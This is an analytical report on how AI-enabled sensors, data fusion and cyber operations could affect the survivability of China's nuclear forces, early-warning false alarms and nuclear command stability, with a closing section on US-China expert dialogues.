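Researchers using commercial images can locate Chinese missile bases precisely but cannot always tell which missiles are there. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese land-based missile brigades, 2026* (2026), a table of the units that operate China's missiles, gives the position of their garrisons to within about ten metres. Yet it does not establish whether the brigade at Leping has the DF-31AG, a nuclear missile that can reach the United States, or the DF-27, which may be conventional. Kristensen and colleagues could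 not tell whether a March 2026 image of the Chifeng base shows a DF-41 or the newer DF-61, because the two launchers look identical.

This work gives a minimum estimate of what American intelligence agencies could do, since they have better images and far more staff. It also shows how exposed a launcher is in peacetime, because an attacker who knows its garrison's location to within ten metres does not have to search for the launcher.

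### Following a vehicle from orbit

Satellites can photograph a launcher only at intervals. To track one continuously, an attacker would want radar that detects moving objects by the change they cause in the echo's frequency. Aircraft have carried such radar for decades, but they would have to fly near or over China to use it.

Distance is the main difficulty for radar satellites. A radar echo weakens with the fourth power of the range, so a satellite 40 times as far away as an aircraft would receive an echo about 2.5 million times weaker, and would need a much larger antenna or far more power. This kind of radar also detects movement by the change it causes in the echo's frequency, so it loses a launcher that parks. The satellite then has to take a radar image and find the launcher among everything else that is standing still.

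Seeing a region and tracking a vehicle in it are separate problems. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) modelled space radars searching North Korea for a target moving at 36 kilometres an hour. It calculated how much of the time the satellites could see the target and how long an average track would last.

The most relevant public estimate comes from *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites, repeatedly simulated whether they would detect mobile launchers, and then planned attacks covering the area where each launcher might be. MacDonald found that tracking the launchers would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. A country with mobile launchers could defeat such a system with cheap or already available countermeasures, so MacDonald thought the system was unlikely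 to upset strategic stability.

The price is the weaker part of this finding, because launches and mass-produced satellites have become cheaper and a government that badly wanted the system could pay for it. The countermeasures matter more, although AI may make some of them less effective. For example, when one lorry drives into a tunnel and three drive out, a program could compare their length, speed and route with the earlier track and estimate which one is the launcher. Current AI is far better at this kind of reasoning than the software of 2021, but no published test has measured how well it identifies real launchers whose crews are trying to hide them.

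The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a large constellation of satellites in low orbit to warn of missiles and track them in flight, rather than to find launchers before they fire. In an article reposted by Space4Peace, the agency's director said that "our job really starts at launch". The United States is also developing radar satellites to follow vehicles on the ground, but it has not published how long they can keep track of one.

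### How many would survive

The average number of survivors is N(1 − p), where N is the number of launchers and p is the chance of destroying each one. With 100 launchers and a 90 per cent chance, ten survive on average. To have even a 50 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need a chance of more than 99.3 per cent of destroying each one.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* calls a completely disarming strike nearly impossible today, but argues that research done with AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

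Ten launchers would survive on average, and if each attack succeeds or fails independently, the number will usually fall between four and 16. But an attacker using AI would probably rely on one model, or several trained on the same pictures, to find all the launchers. A new kind of camouflage that hid one launcher from the AI would also hide any others that used it.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that China has such a trick. If the attacker destroys 98 per cent of the launchers without the trick and only 18 per cent with it, the average is still 90 per cent.

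| | Independent failures | One shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average survivors out of 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Likely results | 4 to 16 survivors | About 2 survivors nine times in ten, about 82 once in ten |
| Chance of destroying all 100 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 8 |

A shared weakness makes both complete success and disaster more likely for the attacker, who cannot tell which to expect because China would save its best deception for a war. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the military's Project Maven, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a flawed model's mistakes could spread through connected systems and give leaders false confidence in what they see. Combining many sensors does not remove this danger if the same model interprets all their data.

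Correlation can also work against China, because if every brigade follows the same training manual, an enemy that learns how one hides may learn how all of them do.

### Wu Riqiang's model

*Living with Uncertainty* (Wu 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to calculate China's chances of retaliating after a hypothetical Soviet attack in 1984 and hypothetical American attacks in 2000 and 2010. Wu Riqiang, a nuclear specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, concluded that China's ability to retaliate "has been and remains far from assured". Beijing accepted this for decades, so he inferred that it needs very little to feel that its deterrent works.

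By Wu's figures, China lacked an assured second strike even before modern AI existed, although Chinese strategists often fear that AI will take one away. China instead had what Wu's earlier article *Certainty of Uncertainty* calls "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker could not be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. Wu adds that this uncertainty must be high enough to deter. AI would therefore weaken China's deterrent by making an attacker more confident, whether or not that confidence was justified.

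According to CSIS, the model assumes that in a crisis China would move its mobile missiles from their garrisons to underground sites closer to where they would fire, and that American sensors would have several opportunities to detect them. The number of opportunities greatly affects a launcher's chance of escaping detection. In an invented example, a launcher that faces a 30 per cent chance of detection on each of three moves has a 34 per cent chance of escaping. If better sensors raised the chance of detection to 50 per cent per move, its chance of escaping would fall to about 13 per cent.

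*Is the Hunt Back On?* uses Wu's detection probabilities to estimate how China's forces in 2025 and 2035 would fare against an American attack. Very few mobile launchers would survive in peacetime. More would survive on high alert, but an attack in the 2030s could still leave at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. The 2030s estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that Beijing stays cautious about how reliable its warheads are. CSIS notes that 30 warheads would devastate American cities, but that supporters of better missile defences think future systems should be able to stop that many.

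These figures depend on detection probabilities that nobody outside the two governments can check, so they are most useful for comparison. They suggest that survival depends more on deciding to disperse in time than on the size of the force.

Wu himself does not think that vulnerability makes war likely. In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu (2021) examined three ways in which a conventional war might turn nuclear by mistake: China firing weapons because it feared losing them, an accidental or unauthorized launch, and an American strike to limit damage. He judged the overall risk "extremely low", provided that both sides took precautions and restrained themselves. The findings of vulnerability and low risk are consistent if Chinese leaders really are content with a small and uncertain number of surviving weapons, but they are harder to reconcile with the hundreds of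 silos that Beijing has built since 2020.

American analysts have long argued over the same calculations. In 2006 two of them claimed that the United States could destroy all of Russia's or China's retaliatory forces in a surprise attack. Blair and Chen (2006) rejected this claim in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examined a more modest aim, which was to limit damage to the United States by attacking China's land and sea forces and their command system and using missile defences against any weapons that survived. They report that Chinese experts had reacted with distrust when Washington would not say whether it accepted mutual vulnerability.

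### Launchers under real attack

For many years the main wartime evidence came from 1991, when American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud missiles. CSIS considers Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025 a closer comparison, because Israel had much more at stake and had prepared for years, even smuggling attack drones into Iran.

Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. If an American attack destroyed the same share of China's 132 mobile intercontinental launchers, about 88 would survive. Finding and destroying them would probably be harder than in Iran, since China is far larger and CSIS does not expect the United States to be sure of controlling the air.

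But Iran's missile fire fell by more than a third. Its first two waves contained 150 missiles, and later ones only tens. A crew that fears attack may keep its launcher hidden instead of firing. Iran needed to fire quickly to affect the war, whereas China could wait days before retaliating for a nuclear attack, as long as its leaders and their communications survived. Forcing crews to stay hidden would therefore weaken China's deterrent less than it weakened Iran's campaign.

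Ukraine attacked Russian bombers the same month. According to CSIS, it spent 18 months preparing to launch small drones from lorries inside Russia, and successfully targeted about 40 aircraft. The bombers were standing in the open at known bases, so the attack is weak evidence of how easily a launcher could be found in the mountains. It is more relevant to Chinese launchers and submarines that have not yet left their bases.

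### Submarines

The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. A sensor that can detect a submarine within five kilometres monitors about 79 square kilometres, so covering the whole sea would take roughly 45,000 sensors. Jia and Wang had this kind of problem in mind when they said there were too few underwater drones. A Lawfare article makes a similar point about American submarines, calling them "small metal tubes scattered across a vast ocean".

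All six of China's nuclear-armed submarines are based on Hainan, so a search can start at the harbour. A half-circle 50 kilometres from the base would need about 16 sensors placed ten kilometres apart. At the same spacing, a line across a strait 250 kilometres wide, roughly the distance from Taiwan to the main Philippine island, would need 25.

A line of sensors detects a submarine only as it passes, so something else must then follow it. A submarine that broke contact and travelled at ten kilometres an hour could, after six hours, be anywhere in an area of about 11,000 square kilometres, and covering that area would take another 144 sensors. China would also look for sensors near its main submarine base and remove them. Its missile submarines usually travel through the South China Sea with ships and aircraft that can track enemy submarines.

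Noise affects these numbers more than anything else. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that the first Jin-class boats were about 100 times louder than the quietest American and Russian ones. If sound spread evenly in all directions, a sensor could detect a boat that loud from ten times as far away, and a searcher would need only a hundredth as many sensors. The sea bends, absorbs and masks sound, so the actual advantage could be much smaller or larger. The newer Jin-class boats are probably quieter, and some experts expect the next class, the Type 096, to be as quiet as Russia's newest submarines.

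AI helps by picking faint signals out of background noise. On the same simple assumption, software that recognised a signal a quarter as strong would double a sensor's range and reduce the number needed for the South China Sea from 45,000 to about 11,000. The open sea would still be too large to fill with sensors. At a harbour mouth or a strait, where a few dozen sensors may be enough, better software could let a navy follow a submarine it would otherwise lose.

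Chinese planners can reduce the danger by keeping the submarines in protected waters, but the Bohai Sea is the only such area from which the JL-3 can reach any of the continental United States. Around 1,000 sensors could cover the Bohai, which is only about 78,000 square kilometres, but an enemy would have great trouble placing them there because China's coast nearly encloses it. Since May 2025, a Jin-class submarine has occasionally docked at Jianggezhuang, an older northern base, for unclear reasons.

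An attacker does not need to track a submarine that is in port. On 8 March 2026, commercial satellite images showed all six of China's missile submarines in port, four at the Hainan base and two at a shipyard on the Bohai. An attacker could have found the whole fleet that day using those images. The US Department of Defense has described China's patrols as "near-continuous", which allows for such gaps.

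CSIS concludes that China's submarines would probably not survive as a deterrent against the United States. Much of the evidence for this comes from geography and engineering rather than recent sensor tests. Western military officials told Reuters in 2019 that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain were already trying to track the submarines as if they carried nuclear weapons, but no government has published how often they succeed.

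### Silos, warning and secrecy

An attacker does not have to search for silos, because their locations are known. CSIS calculates that accurate American warheads would leave no more than two or three silo-based missiles intact, even if China fully loaded its new silo fields over the next decade.

Attacking China's 343 silos with two warheads each would use up 686 warheads. The United States has roughly 1,700 deployed, and CSIS assumes that it would hold half in reserve against Russia. That would leave about 160 for all of China's other nuclear forces, fewer than the 178 needed to cover the area around one launcher last seen an hour earlier. Conventional missiles could replace nuclear warheads against some targets outside the desert silo fields, but the United States might already have used many of them in a war with China.

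Empty silos help in the same way. If only 100 of the 320 desert silos held missiles and the attacker could not tell which, it would use more than six warheads for each missile it destroyed. The Pentagon's count of loaded silos would not help the attacker unless American intelligence also knew which silos were loaded.

Early warning could change the result completely, because a missile that leaves its silo before the attack lands survives whatever the value of p. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) argued in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that American capabilities might push China towards a larger force or launching on warning. China has since built more weapons and the sensors for an early warning counterstrike.

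Much of the evidence that would settle the dispute is secret, and each government has only part of it. The US Navy knows how often it has followed a Chinese submarine, but not how many tunnels, decoys and unused hiding places China is saving for a war. The Chinese government knows where its launchers were on a given night, but not whether an American satellite detected them. Each side can test its sensors on its own vehicles and submarines in peacetime, but it can't rehearse a search for the other's entire force while both are shooting at satellites. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks that countries take.

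## AI in nuclear warning and command, and cyber attacks on them

In an early warning counterstrike, China would launch its missiles before an incoming nuclear attack could destroy them. This would be consistent with Beijing's promise not to use nuclear weapons first unless the sensors were wrong, in which case China would have started a nuclear war.

### Minutes to decide

According to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), China has shown official interest in faster reactions since at least 2015, when a defence white paper prioritised early warning, command and rapid response. Richter and Tom add that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as prerequisites for developing the nuclear force, and hardly mentions false alarms.

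Speed matters because Chinese leaders could have only minutes to decide how to respond to an attack. In a hypothetical case, an American missile takes 30 minutes to reach China, satellites raise the alarm after four, and Chinese crews need eight to receive, check and carry out an order. Leaders who act on the satellite warning alone have 18 minutes to decide. If they wait for radar to detect the warheads 12 minutes before impact, they have four. A missile from a submarine closer to China might arrive in 15 minutes, leaving three minutes to decide even if they act on the satellite warning alone.

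Much of the work before the decision is sorting data. Infrared satellites pick up forest fires, sunlight on clouds and ordinary space launches as well as missiles, and radars pick up satellites and debris. Software that quickly discards the harmless signals leaves leaders more time to decide. In the example, saving two minutes would give them 20 minutes instead of 18 if they relied on satellites, but still only four if they waited for the radar, because software cannot bring the warheads into the radar's view sooner.

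China also seems to have a short chain of command for nuclear weapons. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites American research suggesting that orders would go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. This saves time but leaves fewer officers who could question a mistaken order.

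### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. Engineers can make either mistake rarer by changing how much evidence the system needs before it reports an attack, but with the same sensors and software this makes the other mistake more common.

Lora Saalman, a specialist on Chinese nuclear forces, analysed 904 Chinese technical writings on AI in 2018. Richter and Tom report that the writers mainly wanted to avoid missing an attack, an emphasis that American military analysts did not share. Saalman told Gady (2018), in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, that this emphasis came from a long-standing fear that a new technology or a precision strike would catch China off guard. She said Chinese planners also recognised the danger of false information entering their systems, which partly explained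 their interest in quantum encryption.

The contrast with American analysts may partly reflect the kind of writing she studied. Engineers who work on detection treat a missed target as the problem to solve, whereas strategists write more about accidental war. Chinese experts also had less reason to worry about false alarms in 2018, because China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles and could hardly have launched within minutes by mistake. That protection weakens as China acquires the means to launch on warning, so a preference that was fairly safe in 2018 could now be dangerous.

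Even an accurate warning system can be wrong most of the time when it signals an attack. Suppose a system judges a million alerts, each a heat source or a radar track, and 100 of them are real attacks. It detects 99 per cent of the real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of the harmless alerts. It will then signal 99 real attacks and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9 per cent of its warnings will be correct.

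The next table shows what happens if engineers change the threshold. The first and last rows use invented error rates too.

| Evidence needed for a signal | Real attacks detected | Harmless alerts that cause a signal | False alarms per million alerts | Chance that a signal is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| As in the example | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| Less | 99.9% | 1% | 10,000 | 1% |

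Lowering the threshold almost eliminates missed attacks but multiplies false alarms by ten. Officers who see thousands of false alarms may also stop taking the system seriously, and could then dismiss a real attack it detects.

The chance that a signal is correct depends as much on how common real attacks are as on the quality of the system. If one alert in 100 were real, a signal from the system in the middle row would be right about 91 per cent of the time. Leaders who expect an attack during a crisis therefore have reason to believe a warning they would have dismissed a month earlier, even though the sensors have not improved. No country has ever been attacked with nuclear missiles, so nobody knows what share of alerts would be real in peacetime or in a crisis.

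How sure leaders should be before they launch depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let F be the harm done by launching after a false alarm, and M the extra harm done by waiting through a real attack. Launching does less harm on average than waiting only if the probability of a real attack is greater than F/(F + M). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, leaders need to be more than 50 per cent sure. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as harmful, they need to be more than 99 per cent sure.

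A force that can survive an attack and retaliate later makes M smaller, so its leaders can demand more certainty that an attack is real before they launch. Chinese leaders who expect to lose their mobile launchers and submarines have a larger M and a reason to launch on weaker evidence. Better American tracking of those forces could make a Chinese launch on a false alarm more likely, even if the United States never planned to attack.

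### Confirmation by a second sensor

To prevent a mistaken launch, the American military requires two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack, a practice known as dual phenomenology. Richter and Tom think China has built the equipment to do this but probably does not require it, although they acknowledge that China's procedures are too secret for outsiders to be confident.

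Two Cold War incidents show the value of checking a warning against a second source. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused American screens to show incoming Soviet missiles, but officers checked with the sensors, which had detected none. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and ground radars never detected any missiles. A *PLA Daily* article in 2021 cited false alarms from the same two years as a reason not to automate nuclear retaliation.

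In the earlier example, a second sensor with the same error rates would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to one if the two sensors' errors were independent. The system would still detect 98 of the 100 real attacks, and 99 per cent of its signals would be correct. But if one false alarm in ten had a cause that triggered both sensors, about 100 false alarms would remain and only about half of the signals would be correct.

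Chinese research has concentrated on data fusion, in which software combines readings from several sensors into one judgement. Richter and Tom cite work by researchers linked to a missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang, who wanted to use fusion to make detection faster and more automatic. Fusion can compensate for noise in one sensor and keep working if another fails.

A combined judgement can conceal a disagreement between sensors. For example, a satellite's reading might be 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm, while the radar's reading is five times as likely in a false alarm. A program that multiplies the two ratios will report evidence of 200 to one in favour of an attack. An officer who sees only that figure will be alarmed, whereas a rule requiring both sensors to agree would have prevented a launch. China could keep the benefits of fusion and avoid this problem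 by also showing officers each sensor's reading.

Researchers connected with China's Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Three other Chinese experts proposed comparing several scans and accepting a target only if it kept appearing along its predicted path. Richter and Tom observe that these are all technical remedies. They found few proposals for rules that would slow a launch, and they note that a Rocket Force research official had received praise for removing security measures that slowed command procedures.

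That last example is troubling, but it does not show that he removed a check on nuclear launches. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua's CISS, argued publicly in 2024 that false alarms become more likely as the major powers raise the readiness of their nuclear forces. He was criticising American nuclear policy, but Richter and Tom read his argument as an indirect criticism of China's posture as well.

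Cruise missiles and stealth bombers are harder to handle. They give off much less heat than a ballistic missile, do not follow a predictable arc, and may carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. Richter and Tom believe the PLA wants to detect them mainly to shoot them down. If so, China would not need to decide on nuclear retaliation before they arrived. This would be an advantage because China could not determine from any sensor which kind of weapon they carried.

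### What AI could do for commanders

In 2020, Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors described three nuclear uses of AI: analysing intelligence and helping leaders decide, improving the command system, and giving missile launchers more autonomy. For the first, they expected AI to recognise a nuclear attack faster and more accurately by comparing many sources. They thought more autonomous launchers were technically possible. In Su's translation, the main obstacles they saw were the launchers' reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust them.

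Two years later Han Hongtao gave a fuller account of the command system. Han thought AI could protect communications against jamming and cyber attack, and proposed a network that repairs itself. If an attack cut the line between a headquarters and a missile brigade, software would redirect messages through a satellite or radio link without waiting for a technician.

Reliable communication links may do more for stability than fast analysis. Leaders can wait for better evidence if they expect their orders to get through after an attack, but otherwise they have to decide while the links still work.

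Some Chinese experts also expect AI to separate real warnings from false ones. Even Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who worried about the credibility of retaliation, argued that better reconnaissance could give distrustful governments more credible information about each other. Zhang Dongdong, who feared that AI would help countries disarm a nuclear power, thought it could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement. These hopes and fears are compatible, because Beijing can use sensors to confirm that no attack is coming and still fear that Washington will use them to find China's launchers.

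The Jamestown Foundation cites other scholars who foresee AI that would suggest responses to a nuclear or conventional threat as well as sort data. Leaders would still choose, but the options they are shown can influence their choice. If software offered three ways to retaliate but did not suggest waiting for radar confirmation, a tired leader might not think of waiting.

### Errors, missing data and deception

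People who describe these benefits often describe the dangers too. Wu Xiaolong and the two co-authors, for example, warned about unpredictable and unexplained decisions. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber policy, argued similarly in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and raise doubts about the system in an emergency. An officer who doubts the system might prevent a mistaken launch, but might also ignore a real attack.

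Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing were more worried that people would be unable to intervene. They wrote in 2021 that several countries had partly automated their early warning, command and missile targeting, and that people would struggle to stop a false alarm from an intelligent system. They expected this to greatly increase the risk of misjudgement. They also expected AI to produce more false alarms, whereas its supporters expect fewer. The disagreement is partly about design, because a system that filters signals for an officer leaves more room to intervene than one that sends its assessment directly up the chain of command.

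Both effects depend on training data, which are scarce. Zhao Wei, Ye Jun and Wang Bin wrote in 2022 that AI for military command had few examples to learn from, many without labels showing the correct judgement. Nobody had used data from actual combat to test the programs that assess threats. The problem is worse for nuclear warning. Engineers can record thousands of test launches and harmless heat sources, but they have to simulate attacks, and an enemy might choose one that looks nothing like the simulations.

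Current AI can reason about situations missing from its training data far better than the software of 2022 could, which makes the shortage of training data less serious. But it does not give engineers a way to measure how often a warning system would be wrong. To confirm that the system raises a false alarm on fewer than one alert in a million, they would need to run it on at least several million realistic alerts. They could never check its detection rate against a real attack.

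An enemy or a third party might also deceive the system. Writers from the National University of Defense Technology warned in 2021 that someone could fake a video or recording of a senior leader and leak it to another country's intelligence service. A *PLA Daily* article pointed out the same year that an adversary could also feed a model misleading information.

A fake recording of an American president ordering an attack would not make a missile appear on a Chinese radar, so a separate sensor would offer some protection. But the recording could still convince Chinese leaders that an attack was likely. In the earlier example, a signal was right 9 per cent of the time when one alert in 10,000 was a real attack, and 91 per cent of the time when one in 100 was. If a forgery persuaded leaders to raise their estimate of real attacks by that much, they would trust a false alarm without good reason.

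Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, argued in April 2025 on the Chinese news site The Paper that building AI into nuclear command systems would increase the risk of escalation. His argument is notable because his institute belongs to the Foreign Ministry, although that does not make it government policy.

Supporters and critics mostly agree that people should make the final decision. This principle used to come up less often. Saalman told Gady in 2018 that the Chinese technical and strategic journals she had surveyed contained relatively little discussion of keeping a human involved, though a Chinese speaker at that year's Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, had called it necessary. She also asked whether a person would have time to intervene if machines sped up both the attack and the response.

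Requiring a human to give the launch order leaves open how much AI may influence that decision. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, criticised American military use of AI and warned against letting it have too much influence on decisions about war. The same concern would apply equally to a Chinese leader who received a single AI assessment combining data from many sensors.

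### Cyber attacks on the command system

A cyber attack on a nuclear command system could blind its sensors, display an attack that was not happening, or cut the links that carry orders. It might also only copy information. Spies and saboteurs often enter a network in the same way, so a defender who finds an intruder may not know whether the other side is collecting intelligence or preparing for war.

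Specialists in China and the United States, including Lu Chuanying and Li Bin, jointly wrote *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021). The study gathered unclassified knowledge about cyber threats to nuclear command so that experts from both countries could discuss them.

In 2019, Luo Xi of the Academy of Military Sciences wrote that future nuclear command systems would combine "AI-Cyber-Nuclear" in a "new trinity" (Su's translation). Luo expected autonomous systems to help the command system resist and recover from cyber attacks. They could also attack an enemy's warheads, missiles and command networks, searching for flaws in the enemy's software while hiding their own. Luo concluded that this would weaken strategic stability, because the country with better technology would gain a huge advantage from attacking first and might avoid retaliation.

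The conclusion depends on the attacker knowing that the operation will work. A cyber weapon relies on particular flaws, and the defender can unknowingly remove one with a routine update. The attacker cannot rehearse against the real network without risking discovery. Disabling a network for an hour also leaves the missiles intact, and crews might restore contact by another route. A cautious American leader would have good reason not to risk cities on such an attack, but might still be tempted to combine it with missile strikes and interceptors.

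Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology worried more about panic than about a state deliberately seeking an advantage. They argued that an AI-enabled cyber attack could "paralyse" nuclear weapons systems so quickly that the victim would have little time to detect it, issue a warning or work out who was responsible. This would increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, especially for a country that planned to launch on warning.

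The pressure arises because a sudden blackout of China's sensors is itself evidence of an attack, as an enemy planning a first strike would want to disable them beforehand. Suppose that such an enemy would always cause a blackout, that ordinary faults cause a blackout one day in 1,000, and that leaders see one chance in 10,000 of an attack that day. After a blackout, the chance of an attack rises to about 9 per cent. If leaders had put the chance at one in 100 before the blackout, it would rise to about 91 per cent.

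If faults and minor intrusions caused a blackout on one day in 100, the first of those figures would be only 1 per cent. Frequent intrusions would therefore make each blackout less alarming, but they would also make a real attack easier to conceal. The calculation leaves out the most useful precaution, having other sensors that the same attack could not disable.

Leaders who fear losing contact with their missiles could allow commanders to launch if communications failed. This would make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but it would increase the risk of an unauthorised launch. It would also be hard to reconcile with the Communist Party's insistence on controlling the armed forces. Backup links and protected command posts are safer.

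A conventional war could also damage nuclear warning by accident. Research that Saalman cites indicates that joint theatre command posts would collect and analyse data from China's early warning sensors, even though nuclear orders would bypass them. The same posts would direct conventional fighting, making them obvious targets for American cyber operations. Beijing might see an attempt to disrupt a naval campaign as preparation for a nuclear strike.

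Chinese analysts also worry that terrorists or other outsiders could use "smart intrusions" to set nuclear powers against each other, according to the Jamestown Foundation. They cite efforts by the Bush and Obama administrations to sabotage North Korea's nuclear programme as an indication of what China might face. Those efforts show that the United States was willing to attack a weaker country's nuclear programme in peacetime, but doing so carries far less risk than disabling the nuclear command of a country that can already destroy American cities.

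### AI in cyber defence

AI can be used to protect networks as well as attack them. In *人工智能赋能网络攻击的安全威胁及应对策略*, an article on AI-enabled cyber attacks in general, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2021) expected malicious programs to adapt to their surroundings, cooperate without human direction and evolve. They recommended that China build matching capabilities and test AI tools against live opponents. In *基于人工智能的网络空间安全防御战略研究*, Jia Yan, Fang Binxing and colleagues (2021) wrote that AI suits defence because it can process huge volumes of data from different sources as they arrive. They also wanted China to assess the security of the AI itself, since an attacker who compromised the defensive system might gain access to everything it monitored.

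Saalman writes that in November 2020 the PLA's Strategic Support Force, which then handled space and cyber operations, reportedly awarded EverSec a contract for an AI-based platform to detect and warn of cyber threats. The report does not connect the platform to nuclear command.

Some Chinese writers expect an endless race in which attackers and defenders use AI to find flaws in each other's nuclear systems and repair their own. Others, writing in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021, recommended measures that do not depend on winning that race: spare networks, defences designed for particular facilities, and layouts that are hard for outsiders to map.

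These recommendations look better in 2026, because AI has become much more capable of finding software flaws and writing programs that exploit them. The defenders of a nuclear command system have its code and can search it first. But they must then write a fix for each flaw, confirm that it does not stop orders from getting through, and install it at every isolated site. An attacker needs only one flaw that has not been fixed. Keeping these networks off the internet helps, but maintenance equipment and new components still have to come from outside.

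### What is known about China's own systems

By May 2026, Su's co-author Yuan (2026) was describing nuclear-armed states as already integrating AI into their command systems. This does not necessarily give AI control of weapons, since the AI could be, for example, a program that sorts satellite data for a headquarters.

Saalman's 2026 survey is the most detailed comparison of public evidence on this question. Because China publishes so little about its nuclear command, she used technical, media and industry reports as well as official documents. Her clearest Chinese examples concern sensors. In 2015, the state-owned missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began working on AI that recognises targets and on sensors that combine data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on using AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles,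 which manoeuvre on their way to a target.

Chinese satellites also carry AI. In 2022 the commercial satellite Jilin-1 reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision, and another Chinese satellite used AI to track the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. Precision is the share of identifications that are correct and, as with missile warnings, it would be lower where the objects were rarer than in the test.

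The evidence about weapons is weaker. Saalman's executive summary lists precision guidance for the DF-26 missile and decision-making for the H-6N bomber among the AI functions that China has integrated, but her chapter mostly describes what AI could add to these systems. She found no mention of the JL-2 or JL-3 submarine-launched missiles in Chinese discussions of AI. Even if a missile can steer itself towards a ship, that doesn't show whether a person or an AI system decided to launch it.

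AI planning tools bear more directly on command decisions. PLA researchers have connected an experimental military system to two commercial language models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark, to teach the system about unpredictable human opponents. A team at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly uses AI simulations to help people make decisions. The PLA also uses the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. None of these reports describes a nuclear task, but officers who get used to consulting such tools could continue to do so in a nuclear headquarters.

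In 2018 Saalman told Gady that there was no indication of China putting AI directly into a nuclear platform, and that the extent of its use in nuclear command was "opaque at best". In her 2026 survey she documents many more systems but still cannot identify the stages of a nuclear decision at which China would insist on human control. Public sources show that Chinese engineers want software to combine warning data, but not whether China's leaders would see the separate readings or only the combined result.

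## What Chinese participants have said in talks with US experts

Beijing publishes little about its nuclear command, so American specialists have tried asking Chinese specialists about it in person. They do this in Track II dialogues between scholars and former officials, and in Track 1.5 talks, which serving officials also attend in a private capacity. Participants can discuss ideas that their governments have not adopted, but the Chinese participants know the official line and have good reasons not to contradict it in front of foreigners.

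### Nuclear weapons and Taiwan

The Pacific Forum ran a series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons with Chinese partners until 2019, when the Trump administration stopped funding it. Chinese participants repeatedly asked Washington to accept mutual vulnerability, and American officials would not commit themselves. Specialists from the two countries met in September 2020 at a workshop with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, but the Pacific Forum's nuclear talks did not resume until March 2024.

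That month, Chinese scholars and analysts, including several retired PLA officers, met for two days in Shanghai with a small American team of scholars and former officials. The Americans worried that China might use nuclear weapons, or threaten to, if it were losing a war over Taiwan. David Santoro, who organised the American side, later told Reuters that the Chinese delegates were convinced China could win such a war without nuclear weapons.

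This is an American's account of what the delegates said, and their reply does not fully answer the question. A government that expects to win with conventional forces has no need for nuclear ones, but the Americans were asking what Beijing would do if that expectation were wrong. The reply matches the belief Cunningham and Fravel found among Chinese experts in 2019, that a war with the United States would probably stay conventional. It is less reassuring about Huang Zhong's scenario, in which a country turns to tactical nuclear weapons because it is losing an AI-driven war.

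### A separate channel for AI

In the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, described how the main AI dialogue began. Her centre invited AI experts from around the world to a session in Beijing in July 2019. Afterwards the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, approached Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who chaired the centre, and proposed talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues count 14 rounds by June 2026 in the Chinese team's most recent report, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

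Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, has led the American delegation in recent years. Xiao said the Chinese side had a pool of nearly 30 experts, though not all of them attend every round. The teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, have paid for the talks.

Xiao said the Chinese side had wanted a channel that would prevent misunderstandings. In her view, governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly, so academics should lay the groundwork. After 11 rounds, she thought the experts had come to understand and trust each other, but said political tension had made progress difficult and somewhat limited. She said new American sanctions had also made the talks harder.

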